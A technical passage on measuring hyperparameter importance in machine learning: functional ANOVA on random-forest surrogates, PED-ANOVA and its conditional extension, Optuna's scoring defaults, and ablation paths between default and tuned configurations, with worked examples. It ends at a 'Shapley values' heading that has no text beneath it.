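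Too few predictions can cause the same symptom as too few runs. To measure tunability, Wever and colleagues search for the best predicted score among randomly drawn configurations. With up to 1,000 draws, the results were unstable and included interactions among several hyperparameters that shrank with more draws. Results changed little between 10,000 and 100,000 draws. Drawing more configurations is an easy fix because each prediction takes almost no compute.

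The number of training runs is the main constraint, since few developers of large networks can complete 1,500, let alone 6,000. A log of 100 runs falls between the first two rows of the table. If the surrogate passes its checks, a developer can reasonably use such a log to identify the one or two largest main effects. Fixing all the other hyperparameters at their defaults is risky, because some of them may also matter. In this experiment, batch size had not yet emerged as important after 300 evaluations.

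## Splitting performance variance with functional ANOVA

Once a surrogate model has passed its checks, functional ANOVA splits the variance of its predictions much as the four-run example split the variance of four accuracies, but it handles any number of hyperparameters and continuous ranges. Hutter and colleagues showed how to compute these shares of the variance exactly when the surrogate is a random forest. Before that, exact methods existed for certain Gaussian processes, but researchers using forests had to estimate the shares by sampling.

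### The decomposition

Let θ be a configuration and ŷ(θ) the surrogate's prediction for it. For any subset U of the hyperparameters, let θ_U be their values in that configuration. fANOVA writes the surrogate as a sum with one component for each subset:

ŷ(θ) = Σ f_U(θ_U), summed over all subsets U

With two hyperparameters, the functional ANOVA decomposition has a constant, two main effects and one interaction. With n hyperparameters it has 2ⁿ components, so eight hyperparameters give 256.

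The definition of the components is recursive and starts from the smallest subset:

1. The component of the empty subset, f_∅, is the mean prediction over the whole search space.
2. The marginal a_U(θ_U) is the average prediction when the hyperparameters in U have the values θ_U and all the others range over all their values.
3. Each further component is the marginal minus the components of all smaller subsets inside U: f_U(θ_U) = a_U(θ_U) − Σ f_W(θ_W), summed over every subset W of U except U itself.

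For a single hyperparameter, step 3 subtracts only the mean. For a pair, it subtracts the mean and two main effects. In the four-run example, this gives 90 − 82 − 3 + 2 = 7 for the small batch and low learning rate. For three hyperparameters, it subtracts the mean, three main effects and three pairwise interactions. Each component therefore contains only what the components for fewer of its hyperparameters can't account for.

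The variances follow directly:

- Total variance: V = the average of (ŷ(θ) − f_∅)² over the search space
- Variance of one component: V_U = the average of f_U(θ_U)²
- Importance: F_U = V_U / V

The component variances add up to V, so the importances of all the non-empty subsets add up to 1. The variances add up because each component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its hyperparameters. The product of two different components therefore also averages to zero, so V has no cross terms.

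These averages assume that the hyperparameters are independent and that every value in a range is equally likely. Independence fails if some combinations are impossible. Suppose the developer in the four-run example can't use a small batch with a high learning rate, and applies the same formulas to the other three runs. The learning rate gets 11% of the variance, the batch size 43% and the interaction 25%, which add up to only 79%. The high learning rate now occurs only with the large batch, so the two main effects are correlated and the cross terms no longer cancel. fANOVA avoids this by averaging over the full box of values. But if memory limits rule out large batches for large networks, the shares still include the surrogate's predictions for those combinations.

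### From a tree to exact shares

A tree predicts a single value within each of its boxes, called leaves, so its average prediction over infinitely many configurations is a finite sum of the leaves' predictions, each weighted by the leaf's size.

Suppose two hyperparameters, x1 and x2, each range from 0 to 1. A small tree predicts 0.9 when x1 is below 0.5. Otherwise, it predicts 0.5 if x2 is below 0.5 and 0.9 if x2 is above.

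| Leaf | Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Share of the space | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/4 | 0.9 |

After the algorithm follows every branch from the root and records each leaf's box, as in the table, the remaining steps are arithmetic.

1. **Mean and variance.** The mean is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.8. Three quarters of the space lie 0.1 above it and one quarter lies 0.3 below, so the variance is 3/4 × 0.01 + 1/4 × 0.09 = 0.03.
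2. **Marginals.** To find the marginal at x1 = 0.7, take the leaves whose boxes include that value and weight each prediction by the part of x2's range that the leaf covers. Leaves B and C cover half each, so the marginal is 0.7. At x1 = 0.2, leaf A covers the whole range of x2 and the marginal is 0.9. In the same way, x2 has a marginal of 0.7 below 0.5 and 0.9 above.
3. **Main effects.** Subtracting the mean leaves +0.1 or −0.1 for each hyperparameter, so each main effect has a variance of 0.01.
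4. **Interaction.** In leaf B, the prediction minus the mean and both main effects is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1. The other three quarters of the square also give +0.1 or −0.1, so the interaction has a variance of 0.01 too.
5. **Shares.** Dividing by 0.03 gives one third each for x1, x2 and their interaction.

The tree splits on x1 first, but this doesn't make x1 more important than x2, because the function is bad in one quarter of the square and good everywhere else. As in the four-run example, the marginals don't show the interaction. Raising x2 adds 0.4 when x1 is above 0.5 and nothing when x1 is below, but the marginal for x2 shows only the average gain of 0.2.

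For any number of hyperparameters, Hutter and colleagues prove that the marginal is

a_U(θ_U) = Σ wᵢ cᵢ, summed over the leaves whose boxes include θ_U,

where cᵢ is the leaf's prediction and wᵢ is the fraction of the space of the other hyperparameters that its box covers. For a continuous hyperparameter, the fraction is a ratio of lengths. For a categorical one it is a ratio of counts, so a leaf that allows 2 of 20 options covers a tenth.

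Hutter and colleagues calculate the shares of variance for each tree in the forest separately, then report their mean and standard deviation. These mean shares can differ from the shares of variance in the forest's own prediction. Suppose one tree uses only the learning rate, which moves its prediction by ±2 points, and another uses only the batch size, which moves its prediction by ±1. The average share is 50% for each hyperparameter. But the forest predicts the average of the two trees, in which the effects are ±1 and ±0.5, so the learning rate explains 80% of that variance. The standard deviation across trees would show that they disagree. Individual trees are also noisier than their average, so averaging the shares probably attributes more variance to spurious interactions than splitting the forest's variance would.

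The results are exact for the tree-based surrogate, but not for the neural network. Hutter and colleagues note that if the surrogate's average error across the hyperparameter space is low, its marginals are close to the true ones. This condition is hard to meet when the surrogate is trained on an optimiser's log.

Optimiser logs can make configurations hard to compare fairly, because many optimisers save compute by testing a configuration on only one of several splits of the data into training and validation parts. A configuration that got an easy split would look too good. Hutter and colleagues therefore fit a first forest to configurations and splits together, and use it to predict each tested configuration's average score over all the splits. They then fit a second forest to these averages and decompose that one. This removes much of the unfairness, but the final shares come from a model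 of another model's predictions.

### Why interactions cost more

Calculating one marginal takes a single pass over the leaves. The total cost depends on how many marginals the analysis needs. If there are n hyperparameters with D values each, there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) subsets of size k, and each needs Dᵏ marginals, one for every combination of values. For ten hyperparameters with ten values each, the counts are:

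| Size of subset | Number of subsets | Marginals per subset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 100 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 210 | 10,000 | 2,100,000 |

All the subsets together would need about 26 billion marginals, and continuous hyperparameters can require even more. The prediction changes only where the tree splits, so the algorithm needs one marginal for each interval between split points, but there can be as many intervals as leaves.

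Timings from 2014 show the same growth. CPLEX, an optimisation program, has 76 hyperparameters and therefore 2,850 pairs. On one benchmark, Hutter and colleagues needed 143 seconds to compute all the main effects and almost six hours to compute all the pairwise interactions. These times exclude the training runs, which usually take far longer for a neural network. A developer with a dozen hyperparameters can normally compute every pairwise interaction.

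The shares of variance add up to 1, so subtracting the shares of all main effects and pairwise interactions from 1 gives the total share for interactions among three or more hyperparameters. This total can be found without calculating each of those larger interactions.

Memory was also a concern in 2014. The largest forests had 10 trees with up to 100,000 leaves each, and the search space had 768 hyperparameters with up to 20 values each. Listing the allowed values of every hyperparameter in every leaf would have taken up to 15 billion entries. Each split changes the range of only one hyperparameter, so Hutter and colleagues let the two new boxes share all their other ranges with the box they came from, which cut the storage by a factor of about 20.

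### The results from 2014

Hutter and colleagues first tested the method on Online LDA, the topic-finding program in which the batch size explained 65% of the variance in quality. They also analysed the program's running time, where the forgetting rate explained 54% of the variance and the batch size 21%.

The marginal for running time was U-shaped, since very small and very large batches were both slow. fANOVA can measure an effect like this because it assumes nothing about the shape of a marginal, whereas a simple correlation between batch size and time could be close to zero. Based on the two marginals together, a batch size of around 1,000 appeared to be a good compromise between quality and speed.

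Their largest search space was that of Auto-WEKA, which chooses among dozens of machine learning methods and tunes the chosen one. The space has 768 hyperparameters, including the choice of method. They analysed logs from the optimiser SMAC on a range of data sets and reported five in detail. In all five, the choice of method was the most important hyperparameter.

| Data set | Logged runs | Share of the choice of method | Top three hyperparameters together |
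|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 12,823 | 31% | 45% |
| KDD09-Appentency | 682 | 41% | 60% |
| Amazon | 179 | 58% | 81% |
| MNIST Basic | 129 | 55% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 | 53% | 80% |

Hutter and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a few hyperparameters often cause most of the variation in performance. The Auto-WEKA results are weaker evidence for this than they look. A tree fitted to 99 runs has at most 99 leaves and so at most 98 splits, which means at least 670 of the 768 hyperparameters must get a share of exactly zero in that tree, whether they matter or not. The top three hyperparameters also explain much less of the variation on the two data sets with the most runs. This is what we would expect if having few runs made importance look more concentrated than it is, but it isn't proof, because the data sets also differ in other ways.

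The marginal for a choice of method averages performance over all of that method's settings, including terrible ones, so a method that works tolerably with any settings can look better than one that is excellent when tuned. A developer choosing between two network architectures would usually want to compare their best scores instead.

The broadest test covered seven solvers for hard combinatorial problems, in 16 combinations of solver and benchmark. Main effects explained between 20% and 88% of the variance, and pairwise interactions up to 45%. These four cases show the spread:

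| Solver and benchmark | Main effects | Pairs | Larger combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, hardware and software checking (BMC) | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| SATenstein, random logic problems (5SAT500) | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| CPLEX, CORLAT problems | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| CaptainJack, random logic problems (5SAT500) | 20% | 11% | 69% |

For SPEAR, the rule for choosing the next variable alone explained 87% of the performance variance. Hutter and colleagues were encouraged that main effects were substantial in every case, because people understand them more easily than interactions. Their optimism seems fair for SPEAR, but CaptainJack's main effects leave 80% of the variance unexplained. In four of the 16 combinations, main effects and pairwise interactions together explain less than half of the variance.

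The last column is simply what remains, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of it is noise.

### What current software returns

The original fANOVA package matches the equations most closely. According to AutoML's *Quick Start*, the manual from the research group behind the package, a developer can request the importance of any hyperparameter, a list of the most important pairs, and triples. The package also plots single and pairwise marginals. It returns each share as a fraction of the total variance, without rescaling. In Fanova's *Manual*, which documents an older version, the first hyperparameter of the Online LDA example accounts for 0.057, or 5.7%, of the variance.

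The developer has to tell the package which scale each range uses. OpenML's *van Rijn and Hutter (2018)*, a tutorial that applies the package to support vector machines, skips this step for simplicity and treats every range as linear. As a result, the hyperparameter C, which controls how heavily the model penalises errors, looks rather insignificant, although according to the tutorial it is quite important on a logarithmic scale. The package can also stop with an error if every configuration has the same score, because there is then no variance to divide.

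DeepCAVE, the same research group's program for inspecting tuning runs, uses fANOVA to measure global importance. According to AutoML's *Importances*, the program draws a bar chart with one score per hyperparameter and can show how the scores change with the training budget. The chart doesn't include interactions. DeepCAVE's forest has only 16 trees in AutoML's default settings, so it is worth repeating the analysis with more trees or another random seed before trusting a close ranking.

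Until September 2026, the importance function in Optuna, an open-source tuning library from Preferred Networks, used fANOVA by default. Version 5.0 changed the default to PED-ANOVA, which scores each hyperparameter by how much it matters for reaching the top 10% of trials. The stated reasons are speed, fewer software requirements and support for conditional hyperparameters. Code that relies on the default therefore measures a different kind of importance after the update, and developers who want fANOVA now have to select it explicitly.

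Optuna's fANOVA uses 64 trees and scores individual hyperparameters but not pairs. It also leaves out any hyperparameter that doesn't appear in every completed trial.

fANOVA's importance scores depend on the scale used for each hyperparameter's range. The fANOVA code that Optuna published before version 5 converts logarithmic ranges back to linear ones before fitting the forest, and the release notes for version 5 list no change to this. The largest learning rates then get most of the weight, even if the optimiser searched the range logarithmically. A developer can give every factor of ten equal weight by tuning the exponent (from −4 to −1 for learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1) and calculating the learning rate from it.

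The other is rescaling. By default, Optuna divides the scores by their sum so that they add up to 1. In the four-run example, the learning rate's 14.5% and the batch size's 6.5% become 69% and 31%, the same shares as in the second invented table, which had no interaction. In the one-tree example, the two scores of one third each become one half each. The order of the hyperparameters stays the same, but the reader can no longer see that the scores leave out part of the variance.

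Some published papers report these rescaled scores as shares of the total variance. Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, used Optuna's fANOVA on a method for detecting unusual data, such as fraudulent card payments. Their six scores range from 0.645 for a density threshold to 0.004 for a stopping rule and add up to exactly 1. The threshold's 64.5% is its share of the main effects only, although they describe fANOVA as giving the percentage of variance that each hyperparameter explains. If interactions explained half the total variance, the threshold alone would explain about 32%.

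Kar and colleagues also conclude that their method is robust to the precise tuning of the learning rate and two other settings, since all three have low scores. Low scores can't establish this, because a setting with a small main effect may still be part of a large interaction, as the batch size is in the four-run example.

Developers can check for this by turning off the rescaling, an option Optuna still labels experimental, and subtracting the sum of the raw fANOVA scores from 1. In the four-run example, this gives 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, the full share of the interaction. In a real analysis, the remainder also includes noise and doesn't show which hyperparameters interact, so if it is large, developers need the pairwise shares from the fANOVA package. The check requires Optuna 4.0 or later, because earlier versions have a separate rescaling step inside their fANOVA code.

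## Importance among good configurations and in conditional search spaces

An fANOVA over the whole search space can mostly reflect training failures. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so one run that scores 50 points below the mean contributes as much as 2,500 runs that are 1 point away. In the six-run example, two runs failed, so almost none of the variance came from differences among the four working configurations, which are what local importance measures.

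### Capping bad scores

To address this, Hutter and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced fANOVA to choose a limit before fitting the forest and replace every worse score with it. The limit could be, for example, the default's score or the score that marks the top 25% of configurations. With a limit of 70 in the six-run example, the two failed runs count as 70 instead of 10.

| Share of the variance | All six runs | Floor of 70 | Without the failed runs |
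|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 97.0% | 52% | 14.5% |
| Batch size | 0.1% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Interaction | 2.8% | 46% | 79.0% |

Capping helps a lot, but the shares are still far from those of the four working runs. Each failed run lies 8 points below the new mean of 78 and so adds to the variance. If the developer tried three more learning rates that break training, the capped shares would become 66%, 1% and 33%, even though the working configurations would be the same.

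Watanabe and colleagues make this objection with a single hyperparameter x and a loss of x², capped at 1. The loss is below the cap only when x is between −1 and 1, and its variance there is 0.089 however wide the full range is. Its variance over the full range is 0.156 if x runs from −2 to 2, 0.049 from −10 to 10, and 0.005 from −100 to 100. A hyperparameter with a wide range can therefore look unimportant after capping just because most of its values are equally bad.

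In Hutter and colleagues' own tests, capping at the top 25% reduced the main effects' share of the variance in 15 of 16 combinations of solver and benchmark. For SPEAR, the share fell from 88% to 50% on bounded model checking (BMC) and from 76% to 19% on software verification, a separate benchmark. For CPLEX on one benchmark, it fell from 55% to 2%, and pairwise interactions explained only another 4%. In such extreme cases, they found that most of the original variance came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults. Part of the drop may be due to noise, because capping removes real differences between bad configurations but keeps the random differences between good ones, and fANOVA counts most of that noise as interaction.

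### Varying one hyperparameter around the best configuration

Another method starts from the best configuration found and varies one hyperparameter at a time, using the surrogate to predict the scores. A hyperparameter's importance is the variance in predicted score when only that hyperparameter changes. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* credits this method to CAVE, a program for analysing tuning runs. In the four-run example, the best run has a small batch and a low learning rate. Changing the learning rate takes the score from 90 to 70, a variance of 100, and changing the batch size takes it from 90 to 80, a variance of 25, so the learning rate gets 80% of the importance and the batch size 20%. The method doesn't use the run that scored 88, because it differs from the best run in both hyperparameters.

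Varying one hyperparameter at a time also covers its whole range, including the bad parts. Watanabe and colleagues illustrate this with two hyperparameters, x1 and x2, each ranging from −5 to 5. The loss is x1² + x2² except inside a circle around the optimum, where it is x1² + x2²/100. The circle holds roughly the best tenth of the space, and inside it x2 hardly affects the loss. Over the whole space, the variances are 55.6 for x1 and 60.5 for x2, so x2 looks slightly more important. Averaging only inside the circle gives variances of 0.559 for x1 and 0.059 for x2.

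Even 0.059 overstates the importance of x2, whose direct effect inside the circle has a variance below 0.0001. The rest comes from selecting good configurations. A configuration with a large x2 lies inside the circle only if its x1 is close to 0, so it has a low loss on average. Values of x2 far from the optimum therefore look better inside the circle than values near it. Any analysis of top configurations can have this problem, because selecting on the score makes hyperparameters depend on each other even if the developer sampled them independently.

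### How PED-ANOVA works

Averaging the score inside an irregular region of good configurations takes a lot of computation when there are many hyperparameters. Watanabe and colleagues avoid this in PED-ANOVA by replacing the score with a yes-or-no outcome. The developer chooses a fraction γ that defines the region to analyse, such as the top 10% of configurations, and a smaller fraction γ′ that defines the target, such as the top 1%. A hyperparameter's importance is how much its value alone changes the chance that a configuration from the region is also in the target.

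The formula follows from the definition of a main effect:

1. Give each configuration in the region a 1 if it is in the target and a 0 if it isn't. The mean is γ′/γ.
2. The marginal at a value x is the proportion of 1s among the region's configurations with that value. By Bayes' rule, it equals (γ′/γ) × p′(x)/p(x), where p′(x) is how common the value is in the target and p(x) how common it is in the region.
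3. Subtract the mean, square the result and average it over the region.

This gives the variance of the main effect:

v = (γ′/γ)² × Σ p(x) × (p′(x)/p(x) − 1)²

The sum is the Pearson divergence between the two distributions, which gives the method its name. It is zero if each value is as common in the target as in the region. For a continuous hyperparameter, the sum becomes an integral.

To apply the formula, the program sorts the runs by score, selects the region and the target, and estimates p and p′ for each hyperparameter. It does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every observed value and adds the bumps up. The program then computes each v and usually rescales them to add up to 1. It needs no surrogate model because it works directly on the logged runs.

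In the six-run example, suppose the region is all six runs and the target is the best two, which scored 90 and 88. The low and high learning rates each appear in a third of the runs and half of the target, a ratio of 1.5. The very high rate never appears in the target, so its ratio is 0. The learning rate's divergence is therefore (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Each batch size makes up half of both groups, so the divergence for batch size is 0, and the learning rate gets 100% of the rescaled importance.

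For importance over the whole search space, p can be a uniform distribution, but this is risky with an optimiser's log. Suppose the optimiser used a small batch in 90% of its runs for no good reason, and 90% of its best runs also have a small batch. The divergence for batch size is 0.64 when the best runs are compared with a uniform distribution and 0 when they are compared with all the logged runs, and 0 is the better answer here. Watanabe and colleagues therefore recommend the comparison with the logged runs, but the result then describes importance during that search and not in the search space as a whole.

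### Tests of PED-ANOVA

Watanabe and colleagues first tested PED-ANOVA on a loss with four inputs, each squared and multiplied by a weight. They chose the weights so that the order of importance is x1, x2, x3, x4 over the whole space but x2, x3, x4, x1 near the optimum, where every input is between −1 and 1. With 10,000 random points, PED-ANOVA recovered the overall order. When it measured importance for getting from the top 10% of points to the top 1%, it ranked x2 and x3 highest and x1 lower, as intended, but gave x4 an importance close to zero. This only partly matches the designed order, but an exact match was unlikely because the area near the optimum is just 0.16% of the space.

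The methods also differed over the whole space, where fANOVA gave x2 about 3% of the importance and PED-ANOVA gave it about 20% for reaching the top 10%. Because that outcome is yes or no, all configurations outside the top 10% count the same, so the enormous losses at extreme values of x1 no longer obscure the effect of x2.

PED-ANOVA is also much faster. Optuna's fANOVA took over a minute for 1,000 points and, by extrapolation, would take more than a week for 100,000, while PED-ANOVA processed 100 million within a minute. The speed saves little time on a log of a few hundred neural network runs, but it allowed Watanabe and colleagues to analyse a grid of 41 million configurations from JAHS-Bench-201, the image classification benchmark in which TrivialAugment rose from last place to first. They could use only 10,000 of those configurations for fANOVA. The table gives each hyperparameter's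 percentage of the summed main effects on the CIFAR-10 images.

| Hyperparameter | fANOVA, whole space | fANOVA, capped at top 10% | PED-ANOVA, reaching top 10% | PED-ANOVA, reaching top 1% | PED-ANOVA, from top 10% to top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network width | 1.6 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 35.3 | 9.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 13.2 | 28.3 |
| Operation 3 | 64.7 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
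| Learning rate | 1.4 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Width explains the pattern because most configurations in the top 10% already use the widest of the three options. Width therefore matters a great deal for reaching the top 10% but much less within it. TrivialAugment makes a difference only among networks that are already good. Its importance also rose in the same way on the benchmark's other two image datasets, to 27% and 23% for the last step, compared with about 0.1% or less in an ordinary fANOVA.

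Capping worked fairly well here at the top 10%, where capped fANOVA and PED-ANOVA both ranked width first and the learning rate second. But when Watanabe and colleagues capped at the top 1%, fANOVA still gave width 72% of the importance and TrivialAugment only 8%, because all the narrow networks remained in the calculation. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods disagreed even at the top 10%, with PED-ANOVA giving width 41% and capped fANOVA giving it 4%. Watanabe and colleagues think this is because accuracy barely varies within the top 10% on that dataset.

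They advise removing a hyperparameter from the search only if its importance is low both over the whole space and among good configurations. In this benchmark, the activation function meets both conditions, with an importance below 0.5% in every analysis of the CIFAR-10 images.

### What one-dimensional importances miss

That advice is unsafe when hyperparameters interact. If the region is the four original runs and the target is the best two, the target contains the run with a small batch and a low learning rate and the run with a large batch and a high learning rate. Each learning rate and each batch size then appears in half of the runs in both the target and the region. Every ratio is therefore 1 and both importances are zero, although the combination of learning rate and batch size determines which runs are in the target.

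Watanabe and colleagues derive a formula for combinations, but the computation it needs multiplies with every hyperparameter in the combination, and software such as Optuna reports only the one-dimensional scores. Exact shares of the total variance seem to be available even with many hyperparameters, although Watanabe and colleagues write that they are not, because the total is hard to compute. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the proportion of yeses, which here is k = γ′/γ, so the total is k(1 − k). In the six-run example, the total is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22 and the learning rate's variance is 0.056, so its share is 25%, compared with 100% after rescaling.

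The other 75% is interaction, but a cut-off can create a large interaction share even when the scores themselves contain no interactions. In the second invented table, where the effects add up, only one run combines the better batch size with the better learning rate. If the target is that best run, a third of the yes-or-no variance is interaction, because a run needs both good values to pass. To find real interactions, a developer needs pairwise measures of the scores themselves.

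A small target also adds noise. Optuna recommends at least 5 trials in the target, but even 10 may be too few. Suppose a log has 100 runs and the target is the top 10. A hyperparameter with five equally common values and no effect has an average divergence of 0.36 before smoothing. A hyperparameter with two values has the same divergence if the better value appears in 8 of the top 10 runs. Hyperparameters with many values can therefore look important by chance. On JAHS-Bench-201, the importances began to settle only at around 10,000 points.

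### Conditional hyperparameters

Many search spaces for neural networks contain conditional hyperparameters. For example, the number of units in the third layer exists only if the network has at least three layers. An analysis that treats all hyperparameters alike needs a value for this one even in a two-layer network, where there is none.

In *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, presented at the KDD conference in 2026, Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe extend the method to such spaces. They divide the runs into regimes for each hyperparameter. In one regime the hyperparameter may be inactive, and in others it may have different ranges. Its variance then splits into two parts:

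- **Within-regime variance** comes from changing the hyperparameter's value while the regime stays the same.
- **Between-regime variance** comes from moving between regimes, for instance from runs where the hyperparameter is active to runs where it isn't.

Another hyperparameter decides the regime, so the between-regime part belongs to that one. The extended method, condPED-ANOVA, therefore counts only the within-regime part:

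v = (γ′/γ)² × Σ (aᵢ²/bᵢ) × Dᵢ, summed over the regimes

Here aᵢ is the fraction of the target in regime i, bᵢ is the fraction of the region in that regime, and Dᵢ is the Pearson divergence within the regime. If the hyperparameter is inactive in regime i, it has no values to compare, so Dᵢ is zero.

Their main example has a gate, c, that ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the loss equals x, which lies between −5 and −2, and y is inactive. From 0.5 upwards, the loss equals y, which lies between 2 and 5, and x is inactive. The gate works like a choice between two kinds of network, each with one setting of its own, where the first kind is always better. With uniform sampling and no smoothing, the formulas give these importances:

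| Hyperparameter | Top 50%, both parts | Top 50%, within-regime only | Top 10%, both parts | Top 10%, within-regime only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (the gate) | 33% | 100% | 9% | 11% |
| x | 33% | 0% | 82% | 89% |
| y | 33% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The gate alone decides whether a run is in the top half, and only the within-regime version shows this. To reach the top 10%, a run also needs a low x, so most of the importance shifts to x. The ordinary version gives y as much importance as the gate, even though y is inactive in every run in the top half. Baba and colleagues prove that if the gate matters only through the regime it selects, the ordinary variance of a conditional hyperparameter is always its within-regime variance plus the whole variance of the gate.

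Developers commonly handle inactive hyperparameters by filtering or imputation. Filtering keeps only the runs in which the hyperparameter is active. In the example, this compares values of y only with each other, so x and y get the same importance although no value of y can produce a good run. Imputation fills in a default, such as the middle of the range. Every run in the top half then has y = 3.5, a value that the training never used, and y looks important because it has no other value in those runs. Baba and colleagues found failures of this kind with the original PED-ANOVA, fANOVA and two other importance measures.

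They also tested the methods on YAHPO Gym, a collection of benchmarks that predict scores with surrogate models. The task was to choose among six learning algorithms and tune the chosen one, with 1,000 random configurations for each of six data sets. They then calculated the correlation between each algorithm's best accuracy and the highest importance among its own hyperparameters.

| Method | Mean correlation |
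|---|---|
| condPED-ANOVA | 0.77 |
| PED-ANOVA with imputation | 0.64 |
| PED-ANOVA with filtering | 0.16 |
| fANOVA with imputation | 0.19 |
| fANOVA with filtering | 0.02 |

In a second set of four problems with four algorithms each, condPED-ANOVA averaged 0.72 and PED-ANOVA with imputation 0.37.

These results are weaker evidence than the gate example. Each correlation is computed from only four or six algorithms, none of which is a neural network. The criterion also favours condPED-ANOVA, whose weights aᵢ²/bᵢ are largest for algorithms that are common among the top runs. If an excellent algorithm works equally well with any settings, its hyperparameters should have low importance, but this test would count that as an error. The main evidence for condPED-ANOVA is the proof and the examples where the right answer is known.

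### Conditional settings in Optuna

Optuna 5.0 uses condPED-ANOVA, so its importance scores now include conditional hyperparameters by default. The default region is all the trials, so the scores don't measure local importance. Developers have to set a smaller region to measure it, which Optuna has allowed since version 4.7. With 100 trials, a region of the top 10% and a target of the top 1% would leave only one trial in the target, so a region of the top 50% and a target of the top 10% are more realistic.

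The fractions always refer to the logged trials. When Baba and colleagues repeated the gate example with an optimiser instead of random sampling, the gate was most important for reaching the top 90%, not the top 50%, because most of the optimiser's trials were already on the better side. Optuna drops trials with an infinite score before it picks the target, so a learning rate that always makes the loss infinite does not affect the result.

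Ranges that change continuously are still a problem. If the upper limit for the number of units depends on another hyperparameter, nearly every trial can have its own range, and Optuna treats each distinct range as a separate regime. It discards regimes with only one trial and prints a warning, so an important hyperparameter could get a score of zero. The developer can avoid this by tuning the number of units as a fraction of its upper limit, so that the range is the same in every trial.

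## Dividing an improvement by ablation and Shapley values

Optimisers tend to change many settings at once, even if some of the changes don't help. In *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016), an optimiser tuning the logic solver SPEAR changed 21 of SPEAR's 26 hyperparameters from their defaults. A developer will want to know which of the 21 changes produced the improvement.

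The usual way to find out is an ablation. According to *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021), the most common kind is probably to remove one component at a time from the finished system and measure how much worse it gets. Fawcett and Hoos instead move step by step from the default to the tuned configuration:

1. List the hyperparameters whose values differ between the two configurations.
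2. Starting from the default, try each of these changes alone and keep the one that gives the best score.
3. Try each remaining change on top of the ones already made, keep the best again, and continue until the tuned configuration is complete.

Each change is credited with the gain at its own step, so the credits add up to the whole improvement. With p changed hyperparameters, finding the path for a neural network takes p(p + 1)/2 training runs, which is 36 for eight changes and 325 for 25.

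In five tests on the optimisation program CPLEX, the planning program LPG and SPEAR, at most four changes produced more than 95% of the improvement. For SPEAR on software verification, changing the rule for choosing the next variable produced 99.92% of the improvement.

These percentages depend heavily on how Fawcett and Hoos measured performance. They counted every run that reached the 300-second limit as 3,000 seconds. SPEAR's median time on the test problems was slightly lower with the default configuration (0.50 seconds) than with the tuned one (0.53 seconds), so the improvement came from avoiding time-outs. On the depots planning problems, the first change cut LPG's average time from 38.1 to 1.52 seconds, which was 97.7% of the total gain, but the remaining changes made LPG another 2.3 times faster. Similarly, a change that raises a network's accuracy from 98% to 99% contributes only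 one point to a total gain of 49 points, yet it halves the errors.

Keeping only the first few changes can also be safer than adopting the whole tuned configuration. LPG tuned for a second set of problems, satellite, averaged 2,644 seconds on the depots problems, compared with 38 seconds for the default. With only the first two changes on the satellite path, LPG averaged 6.2 seconds. The approach didn't work on the third set, zenotravel, where even a few changes from the other two sets made LPG far slower than its default.

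### Why the order of changes affects the credit

Suppose the default in the four-run example is the large batch with the high learning rate, which scores 88, and the tuned configuration is the small batch with the low learning rate, which scores 90. Tuning changes both settings and raises the score by 2 points.

| Order of changes | Scores along the path | Learning rate's credit | Batch size's credit |
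|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate first | 88, 80, 90 | −8 | +10 |
| Batch size first | 88, 70, 90 | +20 | −18 |

The method of Fawcett and Hoos changes the learning rate first, because changing it alone gives a score of 80, while changing the batch size alone gives 70. In this order, lowering the learning rate lowers the score by 8 points. If the batch size is changed first, lowering the learning rate raises the score by 20. Removing one change at a time from the tuned configuration attributes 20 points to the learning rate and 10 to the batch size, although the whole improvement is only 2. All these figures are correct, but the value of each change depends on whether the developer has already made the other.

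Fawcett and Hoos therefore run the analysis in both directions. On zenotravel, two settings accounted for 86% of the gain on the path from the default, while two different settings accounted for 88% on the reverse path. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so the pairs are largely substitutes.

An ablation path that changes one setting at a time can place a conditional hyperparameter late even when its effect is large. One of LPG's settings is active only for certain choices of another, which controls how the program searches nearby plans. The conditional setting can't be tested until the other has changed, and that change often gained little by itself. On depots, the conditional setting therefore came last, although it cut the average time from 1.01 to 0.66 seconds. Changing the two together solves this, and Fawcett and Hoos found in early tests that the pair then came much earlier in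 the path.

### Ablation on a surrogate

*Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates* (Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017) replaced the new runs with predictions from a random forest fitted to up to 200,000 runs that the optimiser had already logged. On six benchmarks, computing and checking a path took 1 to 22 minutes, which was 33 to 14,727 times faster than a version that uses real runs and drops weak candidates early.

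The surrogate was less accurate than the real runs. A full ablation found eight important changes across the six benchmarks. The surrogate found five of them and wrongly flagged nine others. Five of those nine came from a single benchmark, where even the full ablation's results did not generalize to the test problems. The surrogate also missed part of LPG's conditional pair because the forest had not learned the interaction.

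A developer with a few hundred neural network runs should probably expect more errors than this, but can check a predicted path by training the configurations along it. With eight changes, this takes only seven new runs, because the default and tuned configurations already have scores.

### Shapley values

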